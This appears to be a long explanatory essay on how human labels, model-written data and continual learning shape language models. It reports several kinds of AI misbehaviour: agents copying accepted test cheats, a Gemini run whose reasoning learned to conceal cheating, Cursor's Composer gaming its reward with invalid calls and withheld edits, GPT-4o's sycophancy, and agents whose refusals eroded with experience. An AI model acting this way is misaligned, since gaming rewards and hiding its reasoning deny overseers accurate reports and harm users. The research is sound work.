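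Training may still be able to make a model resist copying cheats. Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rule every time, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid suggests that differences in alignment training may partly explain this, but didn't test the explanation. Vaid also cites a 2026 study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so resistance in one setting may not carry over to another. Developers could at least test how models behave when they can see other agents' graded work, and include such cases among those shown to raters.

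Overseers can change the examples that agents see during use. Vaid recommends marking code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. The timing of warnings also matters. After a warning from an honest agent, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not marked the cheat as accepted, but 82% did if it had. Starting a new session also helped. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it hadn't. Agents with stored memories may still carry the example into a new session.

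## Models trained on their own output

The agents in Vaid's experiments copied code that other models had placed in their prompts. Developers do something similar when they train a model on text written by another model or by an earlier version of the same model. In many published recipes, people now supply only a small part of the post-training data. But counting their labels is a poor way to judge their influence, because one human decision can shape thousands of training examples.

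### Human labels in released models

OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, by training GPT-3 with human feedback. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors to write example answers to about 13,000 prompts and rank four to nine replies to each of about 33,000 prompts. They trained a reward model on the rankings and then used it to score the language model's replies to 31,000 prompts that had no human labels.

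The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, which bore little resemblance to customers' requests. Against a common baseline, InstructGPT won 73% of comparisons, while the models trained on the public collections won 27% and 30%.

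The number of human labels rose before it fell. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta paid for 27,540 carefully written examples and used them instead of millions from other sources. Its researchers then compared 180 of the human answers with answers from the fine-tuned model and found that the model's were often as good. They shifted their effort to having people compare answers and collected 1,418,091 comparisons, more than eight times as many as in the two sets that Anthropic published in 2022. The reward models were still improving as more data was added.

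These comparisons helped Meta's model learn from its own text. For each prompt, the model wrote several answers, the reward model picked the best, and Meta fine-tuned the model on the selected answers. Meta trained the smaller Llama 2 models on answers from the largest one.

Meta kept buying new comparisons in every round of training, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), and some annotators also edited the reply they had chosen to improve it further. By contrast, NVIDIA used only about 20,000 human-annotated examples for all of post-training, according to its *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), and models produced over 98% of the data for SFT and preference training.

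*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a supervised fine-tuning set of 804,745 examples. An earlier version of the model wrote about 600,000 of them, which are reasoning answers that passed a correctness check. DeepSeek-V3 judged the 66,000 pairs of replies used to train the helpfulness reward model. The Allen Institute for AI's *Olmo 3* (2025) is among the most open recipes, and models wrote nearly all the responses in its post-training data.

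| Model | Human labels and examples | Model-written examples | Automatic rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | Written answers to 13,000 prompts; ranked replies to 33,000 | The replies that people ranked | Reward model, on 31,000 prompts |
| Llama 2 (2023) | 27,540 written answers; 1,418,091 comparisons | The best of several replies to each prompt | Two reward models, for helpfulness and safety |
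| Nemotron-4 340B (2024) | About 20,000 | Nearly all of about 1 million SFT examples; most of up to 300,000 preference pairs | Reward model, answer keys and checking programs |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Edits and checks of early reasoning examples; number not disclosed | Most of about 805,000 SFT examples; 66,000 AI-judged pairs | Fixed rules for mathematics, code and logic; two reward models |
| Olmo 3 Think (2025) | No count of new human labels | About 2.3 million SFT examples; up to 200,000 preference pairs | Programs and an AI judge, on roughly 100,000 problems |
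| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (2025) | Human preferences; number not disclosed | Not disclosed | Reinforcement learning on reasoning and proofs; amount not disclosed |

The last row is typical of closed models. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* lists human preference data as part of the training but gives no quantity. Lambert wrote in 2026 that even among open models, none had been released with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. Lambert adds that many teams new to this kind of training use AI feedback because human data is so hard to buy. The largest companies may therefore still use more human labels than the published recipes suggest.

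The counts also leave out a lot of older human work. NVIDIA used public data sets that included human answers to maths problems and human judgements of individual solution steps, and took some prompts from real users' conversations. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately add synthetic text when pretraining R1's base model, but the web pages it used contained many answers by OpenAI's models, so OpenAI's raters may have slightly influenced R1.

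### From 175 tasks to 52,000 instructions

Some methods grow a large data set from a small human one. In *Self-Instruct* (2022), Wang, Kordi and colleagues began with 175 human-written tasks, each with an instruction and an example. They showed GPT-3 eight instructions at a time, usually six from people and two it had written earlier, and had it continue the list. GPT-3 then wrote examples for each new instruction. A program discarded instructions too similar to existing ones, the rest joined the pool, and the cycle repeated.

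This produced about 52,000 instructions, roughly 300 for each human task. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on them raised its score on a collection of unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 of an early InstructGPT model. But the researchers checked 200 of the instructions, each with one example, and found that only 54% were right in every part. GPT-3 seems to have learned mostly to treat a prompt as a request, which it can learn even from examples with wrong answers.

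People influence Self-Instruct by choosing the seed tasks and setting the rules for discarding instructions. Those rules mainly check that an instruction is new, so the quality of the answers depends almost entirely on the model.

Alpaca, the data set that LIMA's 1,000 examples outperformed, started from the same 175 tasks, but its answers came from text-davinci-003, a model trained on feedback from OpenAI's raters. Those raters' preferences therefore influenced models trained on Alpaca, even though a count of Alpaca's labels would not include them.

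### Principles in place of labels

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic used written principles to train a model to refuse harmful requests, so that people did not have to label which replies were harmful. They started with a model already trained on human feedback to be helpful, then trained it further in two stages.

In the first stage, the model answered a harmful request. The researchers then gave it a principle, drawn at random from a list of 16, and told it to criticise its answer by that principle and rewrite it. They repeated this several times for each request, then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers.

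In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two replies to each harmful request. Another model was given both replies and a randomly chosen principle, and picked the better reply. The probabilities it gave to "A" and "B" became the label, so a close comparison might be labelled 55% A instead of 100% A. A reward model was trained on about 183,000 of these AI judgements and about 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then trained the fine-tuned model to write replies that the reward model scored highly.

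The AI applied each of the 16 principles in more than 11,000 judgements on average. Changing "choose the less harmful reply" to "choose the more cautious reply" in just one principle might therefore have changed thousands of labels. People also wrote many of the harmful requests and supplied all the helpfulness labels, so training still included human feedback.

The model's prior still matters a great deal, because a sentence about harm doesn't list what is harmful. The model fills in the details from its pretraining and from the feedback that made it helpful. In one test, Bai and colleagues found that using more principles made the rewrites more varied but did not improve their harmlessness scores. Perhaps one or two principles were enough to bring out most of what the model already associated with harmlessness.

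### Pairs that need no judge

A developer can also make comparisons without asking a person or a model to judge them. Lambert gives the example of asking for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. The developer asks a model for the poem twice, once with the condition about the letter and once without it. The first poem becomes the preferred reply to the full request, and the second becomes the rejected reply.

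Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, applied the idea to general quality by pairing replies from a stronger and a weaker model and always treating the stronger model's reply as better. They used replies from models with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters to train a model with 8 billion. It matched the version its developers had trained on comparisons that relied on much stronger models, including GPT-4o.

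Preference training can improve a model even when the replies being compared are worse than its own. Suppose the model solves 80% of problems, and the replies come from two writers that solve 60% and 30%. Imitating the stronger writer would pull the model down towards 60%. Preference training instead shifts the model in the direction that separates the stronger writer from the weaker one. If the stronger writer checks its arithmetic more often, the model learns to do so more often than it did before.

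Olmo 3 was trained with this method using two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which have 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. Training Olmo 3 to imitate more of the larger model's answers lowered its scores, but training it on pairs of answers from the two models raised them.

Humans only choose the prompts and make a single judgement, that the larger model is better, which applies to up to 200,000 pairs. The judgement is right on average, but the two models also differ in many ways unrelated to quality. If the larger model flatters users more or refuses more requests, the pairs favour those habits just as consistently, and no rater checks individual pairs.

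### The model's own attempts

In RLVR, people influence training through the problems and the way a program checks the answers. DeepSeek collected 7,655 programming problems from two competition websites, but the sites had not published the tests that decide whether a solution works, so DeepSeek had one of its models write programs to generate test cases. The researchers kept the test cases that known correct solutions passed and that caught known wrong ones. Past competitors' solutions therefore helped determine the reward for every later attempt, even though the competitors never rated a model.

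DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning without any supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model, R1-Zero, reasoned well, but its output mixed languages and was hard to read. To prepare a more readable version, DeepSeek took thousands of reasoning prompts, had R1-Zero attempt each several times and kept the correct, legible attempts. Human annotators rewrote some of these in a natural, conversational style. A language model used the rewritten attempts as examples for rewriting the rest, and people checked the results. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts the finished set at over 100,000 samples.

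As a result, R1's reasoning uses "I" more often than R1-Zero's, which mostly uses "we" or avoids the first person. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that such lively reasoning mainly reflects choices by DeepSeek's engineers and may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

Another rule rewarded the model for the proportion of its reasoning written in the right language. DeepSeek tested this rule by removing it, a kind of test that published training recipes rarely include. With the rule, the model did slightly worse on its tests, but its output was easier to read. This simple calculation, chosen by people, affected every kind of answer the model gave.

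### Fewer labels with more leverage

If a judge trained on 10,000 labels ranks 300,000 pairs, it ranks about 30 pairs per label. The extra pairs add no new information about what the raters wanted, as the earlier count of bits showed. But they extend the influence of a small number of labels, along with any mistakes, to far more prompts than people could have read.

NVIDIA's recipe is close to this example. Human annotators scored replies on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity to produce the 10,000 examples for its reward model. NVIDIA then used the reward model to rank most of the preference pairs and remove weak conversations from the SFT data. It had first used an ordinary language model as the judge. On difficult pairs of chat replies, that judge agreed with the reference labels 54% of the time, barely better than guessing, while the reward model agreed 87% of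 the time. The two judges may have differed in other ways, but the human labels probably account for much of the gain.

DeepSeek published scores for each stage of R1's training, which give some idea of how each kind of signal affected the model. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often an AI judge prefers the model's replies to a reference model's, IF-Eval tests whether the model follows precise instructions, and AIME 2024 is the set of competition problems used to test LIMO and s1.

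| Version | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IF-Eval | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero: reinforcement learning only | 24.7 | 46.6 | 77.9 |
| After SFT on the readable examples | 50.1 | 71.7 | 59.0 |
| After reinforcement learning on reasoning | 55.8 | 72.0 | 74.0 |
| After SFT on about 805,000 examples | 62.1 | 78.1 | 78.1 |
| R1: after mixed reinforcement learning | 87.6 | 83.3 | 79.8 |

Training on the readable examples produced a model that followed instructions far better than R1-Zero but scored nearly 19 points lower on competition problems. Reinforcement learning on reasoning then restored most of the lost ability but hardly changed instruction following. Each kind of training mostly affected the skills it targeted, regardless of how many examples it used.

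The last row is more striking. The AlpacaEval score rose by 25.5 points over the whole stage, while the AIME score rose by 1.7. The stage used preference rewards in only the final 400 of its 1,700 steps, because longer training with them led the model to exploit flaws in the reward model. Some of the AlpacaEval gain may have come from training that resembled the test. DeepSeek-V3 had judged the training pairs with a prompt from another test that uses an AI judge, so R1 may have learned what AI judges like as well as what people like.

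None of this shows that people's influence has grown overall. Apart from the test of the language rule, the papers on these recipes report no experiment that changed a human contribution and retrained the model. The recipes do show where a change would have the widest effect. Google DeepMind concluded from its comparison of Gemini models that SFT is a high-leverage place to intervene, and its interpretability team plans to work there. The people with the most influence over such a stage are now often those who write the prompts, principles and filters, and there are far fewer of them than there were raters.

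### A love of owls in a list of numbers

Developers usually filter model-written examples for wrong answers, bad formatting or harmful content. Cloud, Le and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that such filters can miss part of what a model passes on. They instructed a teacher model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. A program removed any output that wasn't numbers in the right format. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano, the student, on 10,000 of the lists. When asked for its favourite animal in various ways, the student named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training.

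The effect can go beyond a one-word answer. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), students of a cat-loving teacher gave replies such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" The traits can also be harmful. Cloud and colleagues used a teacher that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code, and they also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student still gave misaligned answers to about 10% of open questions, while students of ordinary teachers almost never did.

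Students trained on numbers from a teacher with no special instruction did not come to prefer owls, so training on numbers does not by itself cause the change. Putting numbers from the teacher that preferred owls in a model's prompt also had no effect, and models asked to spot the trait in the data could not do so reliably. This suggests that the numbers did not contain a hidden code about owls, since another capable model might have been able to read it.

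The strongest clue is that the trait usually did not pass between different base models. For example, numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano did not affect a Qwen student. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were an exception, apparently because they started from the same weights.

A short calculation shows why shared weights matter. Let θ₀ be the weights that the teacher and student both start from, and let t be a small change that gives the teacher its trait. The matrix J describes how much each output moves when each weight moves, so the teacher's outputs differ from the original model's by about Jt. If the student trains to reproduce those outputs by reducing the squared error, its first step is

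s = η JᵀJt

where η is the size of the step. How far this step goes in the teacher's direction depends on

s · t = η ‖Jt‖² ≥ 0

The result can never be negative, so the student's first step never takes it away from the teacher's change. The student moves at least slightly towards that change unless the teacher's outputs on the training inputs match the original model's. The calculation holds even if the inputs have nothing to do with owls. For a student with different starting weights, the same numbers correspond to different changes, and the argument no longer holds.

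Cloud and colleagues proved a more general version of this and tested it on small networks that recognise handwritten digits. The teacher learned to recognise digits and had three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. They then trained a student with the same starting weights to match only those three outputs, using images of random noise. The student recognised more than half of real digits correctly, compared with 10% by guessing.

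The calculation covers one small step and doesn't predict the strength of the effect, which varies in practice. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* notes that other researchers have reproduced the effect in Google's Gemma-3-4B, but that students inherit the trait only sometimes. The paper concentrates on open models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. It attributes the effect to the small adapters used in low-rank adaptation (LoRA). If this explanation is right, the effect may be less of a risk for a company that updates all of a model's weights. But the digit networks did not use adapters, so LoRA can't be necessary in every case.

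The condition that Cloud and colleagues identified is common in real training. R1 learned from text by R1-Zero, which had the same base model, and Llama 3's developers sampled training data from their own latest models. If an earlier version has picked up an unwanted tendency, removing every example that mentions it may not be enough. Using text from an unrelated model, as Olmo 3's developers did with the Qwen pairs, reduces this risk, but the text can still pass on habits through its content. Liu and colleagues' models, for instance, passed on political leanings through answers to ordinary questions.

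### Thumbs up for flattery

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

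Suppose the main signal scores a flattering reply one point lower than a frank one, and users' ratings score it two points higher. If the main signal has 90% of the weight and the ratings have 10%, the flattering reply scores 0.7 points lower overall. If the split is 60% to 40%, it scores 0.2 points higher. The number and content of the ratings are the same in both cases. The training favours a different reply only because the weight changed, and a few people at the company choose that weight.

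OpenAI didn't publish the real weights or say how the model would have behaved without the new reward, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy came from users' ratings. It called its explanation an early assessment. In a statement a few days earlier, which the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

In this case human feedback had too much influence, or the wrong kind. Lambert mentions an open question about whether the person who wrote the prompt should also rate the reply, since this may encourage sycophancy. With thumbs ratings, the same person always does both. For example, someone who asks whether to quit their job may well prefer a reply that calls the idea brave.

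More feedback of the same kind could not have revealed the problem. In a trial before release, users seemed to like the new model, and its results on OpenAI's automatic tests looked good, but none of the automatic tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision. Once the problem was clear, the company reduced much of the harm within hours by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. Restoring the old model took about another day.

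### A penalty on written reasoning

Developers read a reasoning model's written thoughts to find out whether it is cheating, as Vaid's agents did. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes the second mistake, in which a Google training run accidentally applied a penalty for cheating to the written reasoning as well.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26%, but words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in its reasoning, so anyone who watched only the reasoning would have seen a great improvement. The share of cheats that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

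If the number of cheats also rose by 26%, the number that the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, while the number it did mention fell by only about a tenth. Most of the 61% drop would then have come from the model writing less about each cheat. This estimate is rough because the two measures may not match exactly.

A model penalised for writing about cheating in its reasoning can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by not mentioning it. Leaving it out is often easier to learn, because the model can keep whatever reward the cheat earns. Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty could not depend on the reasoning. The model in that run kept mentioning its cheats about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty on reasoning was what made the other model stop mentioning them. The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any released model, so the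 size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere. Google gives this result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

Such accidents have also affected a major model. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that Anthropic exposed the written reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to its training signal in about 8% of training episodes, and that this was at least the company's second such incident. The post argues that this makes the reasoning a much less trustworthy sign of what the model intends. Even if every label is correct, a model can learn the wrong lesson when the training code applies the labels to the wrong part of its output.

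## Models that keep learning after release

Google and Anthropic found their mistakes in training runs that they controlled. In continual learning, a model also learns after release from its users, its tools and the results of its own work, and its developer chooses little of that material. Human feedback could therefore become a shrinking share of what the model has learned from, even if it had a large effect before release.

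### Notes, retrieved text and new weights

The simplest way to carry a lesson into later conversations is to store a short text, such as "prefers metric units", and add it to later prompts. Retrieval finds a passage relevant to the current task, for example in a company handbook or an old conversation, and adds it to the prompt. Both methods rely on in-context learning, so their effect ends when someone removes the text. A weight update changes the model itself, so it can affect prompts unrelated to the experience that caused it. Developers can't read the change directly from the weights, but they can undo it by returning to a saved copy.

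The memory features of ChatGPT and Claude work with stored text. In April 2025, ChatGPT began to use past chats as well as its list of saved notes. It does this through a process OpenAI calls dreaming, which reviews the chat history in the background and picks out what to remember. *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that a version introduced in June 2026 also revises memories over time. *Anthropic is letting Claude agents 'dream'* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Anthropic launched a feature of the same name that reviews an agent's recent work to find recurring mistakes. According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, the memories are files that developers can export and manage, and agents can share what they have learned with each other.

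Even text can be hard to delete. Rojas (2026), in *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation*, points out that when a user deletes a ChatGPT conversation, the memory summary built from it can remain for another 30 days.

### Forty labels and 400 episodes

The counting model, which weighs labels against a prior, gives a first estimate of how experience changes the influence of human feedback. Suppose training determines how often an agent admits that a task has failed. As in the earlier example of a weak prior, the agent starts with a rate of 50% and a prior equivalent to 10 labels. If it then receives 40 labels in favour of admitting failure, those labels have 80% of the total weight and raise the rate to 90%.

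After release, the agent learns from 400 episodes of work, each of which counts as much as a label. The weight of the labels falls to

40/(10 + 40 + 400) ≈ 9%

The prior now has about 2% of the weight and the episodes have 89%. The effect on the agent's behaviour depends on several assumptions.

| What happens after release | Weight of the labels | Rate of admitting failure |
|---|---|---|
| Every episode rewards hiding failure | 9% | 10% |
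| 90% of episodes reward admitting failure | 9% | 90% |
| Every episode rewards hiding failure, but counts for only a tenth of a label | 44% | 50% |
| Every episode rewards hiding failure, and raters add one new label per episode | 52% | 52% |

If experience favours the same behaviour as the raters, their labels can lose most of their influence without the agent acting any differently. But the agent then behaves well because honesty works in its job, and it might stop behaving well if the job changed.

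The calculation also treats the episodes as independent of the labels, which they rarely are. Suppose nothing outside the agent rewards either behaviour, and each episode reinforces whatever the agent did. An agent that starts at 90% admits failure in about 90% of its episodes, so on average it stays at 90%. If the raters had asked for the opposite, it would have started at 10% and, on average, stayed there. The labels have only 9% of the weight, but reversing them would change the result by 80 percentage points. When a model learns from its own behaviour, early feedback can keep influencing it by shaping the experience it learns from.

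Other assumptions make the outlook worse. If each new episode reduced the weight of everything before it by 1%, the original labels would keep less than 2% of their weight after 400 episodes. Only renewed oversight can make up for losses like this indefinitely. In the equal-weight model, if raters add r labels per episode and each label counts as much as w episodes, the weight of the labels approaches

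rw/(1 + rw)

however long the agent runs. One label for every ten episodes, with each label worth ten episodes, would keep the raters' weight near 50%.

When a text memory has limited length, advice on one subject can be diluted as advice on others is added. In an experiment from *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) that measured only skills, an agent kept a single strategy prompt while working through 200 tasks from four groups in random order. Advice about one group, a set of database questions, fell from 37.0% of the prompt after 50 tasks to 5.8% after 200, even though those questions kept arriving. Advice about a second database grew from nothing to 22.8%. By the end, the agent did worse on both databases than it had with its original prompt, so a larger share of the prompt did not guarantee better performance.

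### Learning new skills without losing old ones

Training on something new can also damage what a model learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much a model forgets after SFT and after reinforcement learning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, trying dozens of settings for each method. They then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks covering common sense, general knowledge, instruction following and programming.

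Reinforcement learning improved the new skill and left scores on the old tasks nearly unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning could reach a similar level on the new task, but only with much larger losses on the old ones, and the losses were worst after training on mathematics. The reinforcement learning runs had no penalty for moving away from the original model, so a penalty can't explain the difference.

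The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the old and new models on the new task's prompts. A curve based on this divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in small image-recognition networks and 71% in the language models. In the small networks, the size of the change in the weights predicted forgetting much less well.

Reinforcement learning changes a model less than training on demonstrations does, because the model learns from its own outputs. In the earlier example, feedback raised a model's three correct methods from 6%, 3% and 1% of its answers to 60%, 30% and 10%. The new model's KL divergence from the original is ln 10, or 2.3, the smallest possible for a model that always answers correctly. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal prove, under simplifying assumptions, that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward reaches this closest solution.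 Training on demonstrations that all used the third method would give the same accuracy but a KL divergence of ln 100, or 4.6.

When the researchers calculated which correct labels would change the small network least and trained it on those, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. They don't know why larger changes damage old skills, or whether the pattern holds in frontier models.

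Reinforcement learning needs a reward, which many tasks lack. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) gets a similar benefit from example answers by using the same model as teacher and student. The teacher sees a question and an expert's answer, while the student sees only the question. The student writes a reply, and training moves its probability for each token towards the teacher's. On a tool-use task, the model solved 42% of problems without help and 100% when it could see an expert's answer. The teacher was also about half as far from the original model as a version trained by SFT.

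The researchers trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on tool use, science questions and medicine in turn. With self-distillation, the model kept each skill as it learned the next, but with SFT, its performance on each skill fell soon after training moved on. The researchers also taught models about natural disasters that happened in 2025, after the models' original training data ended. Models trained with self-distillation answered 89% of questions fully correctly, compared with 80% for SFT. On questions that depended on the new facts only indirectly, the scores were 98% for self-distillation and 80% for SFT.

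Self-distillation took roughly four times as long as SFT, and its success depends on how well a model learns from its prompt. On the science questions, it did worse than SFT in a 3-billion-parameter model but beat it by four points at 7 billion parameters and seven points at 14 billion. It worked poorly for large changes, such as turning a model that answers directly into one that reasons first.

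Neither study measured a model's values. One of the six benchmarks tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, but none tests whether they refuse harmful requests or seek power. If the findings extend to values, training a model on its own attempts should preserve more of what it learned from human feedback, but also its bad habits.

### Agents that become less safe with experience

An agent can refuse fewer harmful requests even when its weights never change. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had an agent built on Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-480B work on software problems for three rounds and write down useful strategies. They then asked it for malicious code. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the strategies in its prompt and 54.4% with them. The share of requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

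The strategies came from ordinary programming work, so a reviewer looking for harmful memories might have found none. The comparison doesn't show whether the strategies' content mattered or whether any long prompt about getting code to work would have had the same effect. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision raised the refusal rate to 66.9%, recovering just over a quarter of the loss.

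In another experiment, the researchers gave seven leading models a record of past actions and the feedback each action had received. The 40 cases covered sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured a user with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breaths, because that approach had succeeded in the record. Models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 followed the successful pattern against the interests of the user or the company in more than 60% of cases. Without the record, none of the models did so. The researchers wrote the records by hand, so the result shows how strongly models follow a misleading record but not how often such a record would arise.

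In a longer simulation, a customer-service agent handled 100 rounds of conversations, and the researchers tested it on ten questions after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it then began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. That single episode outweighed dozens of earlier ones, which could not happen if every episode had equal weight.

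Updating the weights led to a more gradual decline in safety. Shao, Ren and colleagues tested several models that had trained on tasks they generated themselves, and all of them became less safe. In two models that the researchers tracked over 200 training steps, safety scores drifted downwards. The decline affected a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had already been through post-training, as well as several models that had started as base models and so had little safety training to lose. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one model's score only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

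The way a system organises its work can also affect how often it refuses malicious requests. An automatic search for a better way to solve programming problems produced a method that makes three attempts and combines them. This method lowered the refusal rate for malicious requests from 36.3% to 5.6%. Its final step tended to choose the most detailed answer, which could also be the most harmful.

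All these tests measured safety behaviour, such as refusing a request or avoiding a phishing site, so they can't show that an agent's values changed. A prompt full of programming strategies might lower the refusal rate simply by making a malicious request look like another programming problem.

### Learning from users' reactions

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, trained a personal agent on users' responses to its replies. A judge model used each response to score the agent's reply as good, bad or neutral. If the response contained a correction, such as "you should have checked the file first", the judge also turned it into a hint. A copy of the agent's model recalculated the probability of each token in the original reply with the hint as input, and training moved the agent towards those probabilities. A one-sentence correction could therefore provide much more information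 than a single score.

Language models played three users with different preferences. A student wanted homework answers without signs of AI writing, such as bold text. A teaching assistant wanted feedback of at least 100 tokens, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. Training counted as successful when the agent's first reply, given before the user had mentioned the preference, suited the user in three sessions in a row.

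When all three users shared one model with 4 billion parameters, this took about 10 sessions on average with the full method. It took about 14 sessions with scores alone and about 30 with hints alone, since many reactions contain no correction. When each user had a separate model, the full method took 15 sessions, about the same as systems that only stored text memories. The speed advantage therefore came from sharing a model, which also meant that each user's reactions changed the agent the others received.

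The experiment measured only style, but the student's preference also rewards the agent for helping to hide the use of AI. Work on emergent misalignment suggests that this might make the agent more willing to help with other kinds of deception, which a style test can't show.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method used in Cursor, a commercial coding tool. The company released a version of its Composer model, collected billions of tokens from interactions with it, and converted users' reactions into rewards. It then updated all the model's weights, tested the new version and released it. The cycle took about five hours. In a comparison on live users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

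Composer also learned to avoid penalties without doing better work. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

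Jackson and colleagues argue that a trick is less likely to satisfy real users than to pass a simulated test. Their argument is plausible for code that users can run, but less reassuring for advice, since many users seemed to like the version of GPT-4o that flattered them.

### How experience might change a model's goals

The trials measured skills, style and safety behaviour. Discussion of whether continual learning would also change a model's goals is still mostly theoretical. The 2026 essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes several ways this could happen.

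Developers can remove post-training tasks that teach bad habits, but after release the model learns from the tasks its job involves. People who bill by the hour can become less honest about how they spend their time, and people who work in sales often become better at manipulation. An agent could change in similar ways if it learned mainly from success at such work. The essay describes the homework experiment as arguably an early example of poor incentives. It adds that jobs lasting weeks might favour agents that plan for long-term results.

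A model might also change its goals by thinking about them. The essay uses the researcher Richard Ngo's term "value systematization" for a process in which an agent comes to treat its old values as special cases of something simpler and broader. People do this when they start with ordinary moral intuitions and become utilitarians, who care mainly about maximising welfare. Suppose an assistant has learned to be both honest and helpful, and a frank answer would upset a user. It could decide that honesty matters only when it helps people. If it had a lasting memory, it could apply this conclusion to thousands of later cases instead of losing it when the conversation ended.

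The essay predicts that conflicts like this will make agents reflect on their goals, and unfamiliar situations or a new view of the world could do the same. Developers may also encourage this reflection. Anthropic, for example, writes in its constitution for Claude that it hopes Claude will reflect on its values and genuinely endorse them. Reflection could have good results, such as greater concern for animals, but its outcome is hard to predict. The essay acknowledges that other researchers disagree about how likely agents are to question their main goals.

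Shared memories or weight updates could then spread a changed goal between copies of a model. The essay cites researcher Alex Mallen's argument that some goals would spread more easily than others. A copy whose goal is lasting influence has a reason to leave memories that give later copies the same goal, unlike a copy that aims only to finish its current task. Vaid's experiments showed cheating spreading between agents, but they didn't test whether goals spread in this way.

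Continual learning would also end what the essay calls the last-mover advantage of safety work. At present, a developer can finish safety training, test the result and release the same weights. If the model kept learning, later experience would continue to shape it after that training. Tests before release would be less informative, because testers would struggle to recreate months of memories in which each event led to the next. Removing dangerous information from the pretraining data would also protect less if the model could learn it later, perhaps from a malicious user who supplied it one harmless-looking piece at a time.

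The fine-tuning experiments support part of this argument, since small amounts of later training often changed behaviour that earlier training had established. But safety training has never fully determined how a model behaves afterwards. Prompts already change a released model's behaviour, and a system that adds only text memories carries that influence from one conversation to later ones without changing the tested weights.

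### Keeping oversight in place

A model's existing values could protect it by shaping what it learns from experience. An honest accountant who finds a way to steal may see it as a weakness to report, while a dishonest one sees an opportunity. Inoculation prompting gives this idea some support, because models learned different lessons from the same answers when the prompt explained them differently. Self-distillation is related, since the model itself is the teacher that interprets each example. But this protection can fail, as it did when the customer-service agent drew the wrong lesson from a single refund. A misaligned model's values would also help it stay misaligned.

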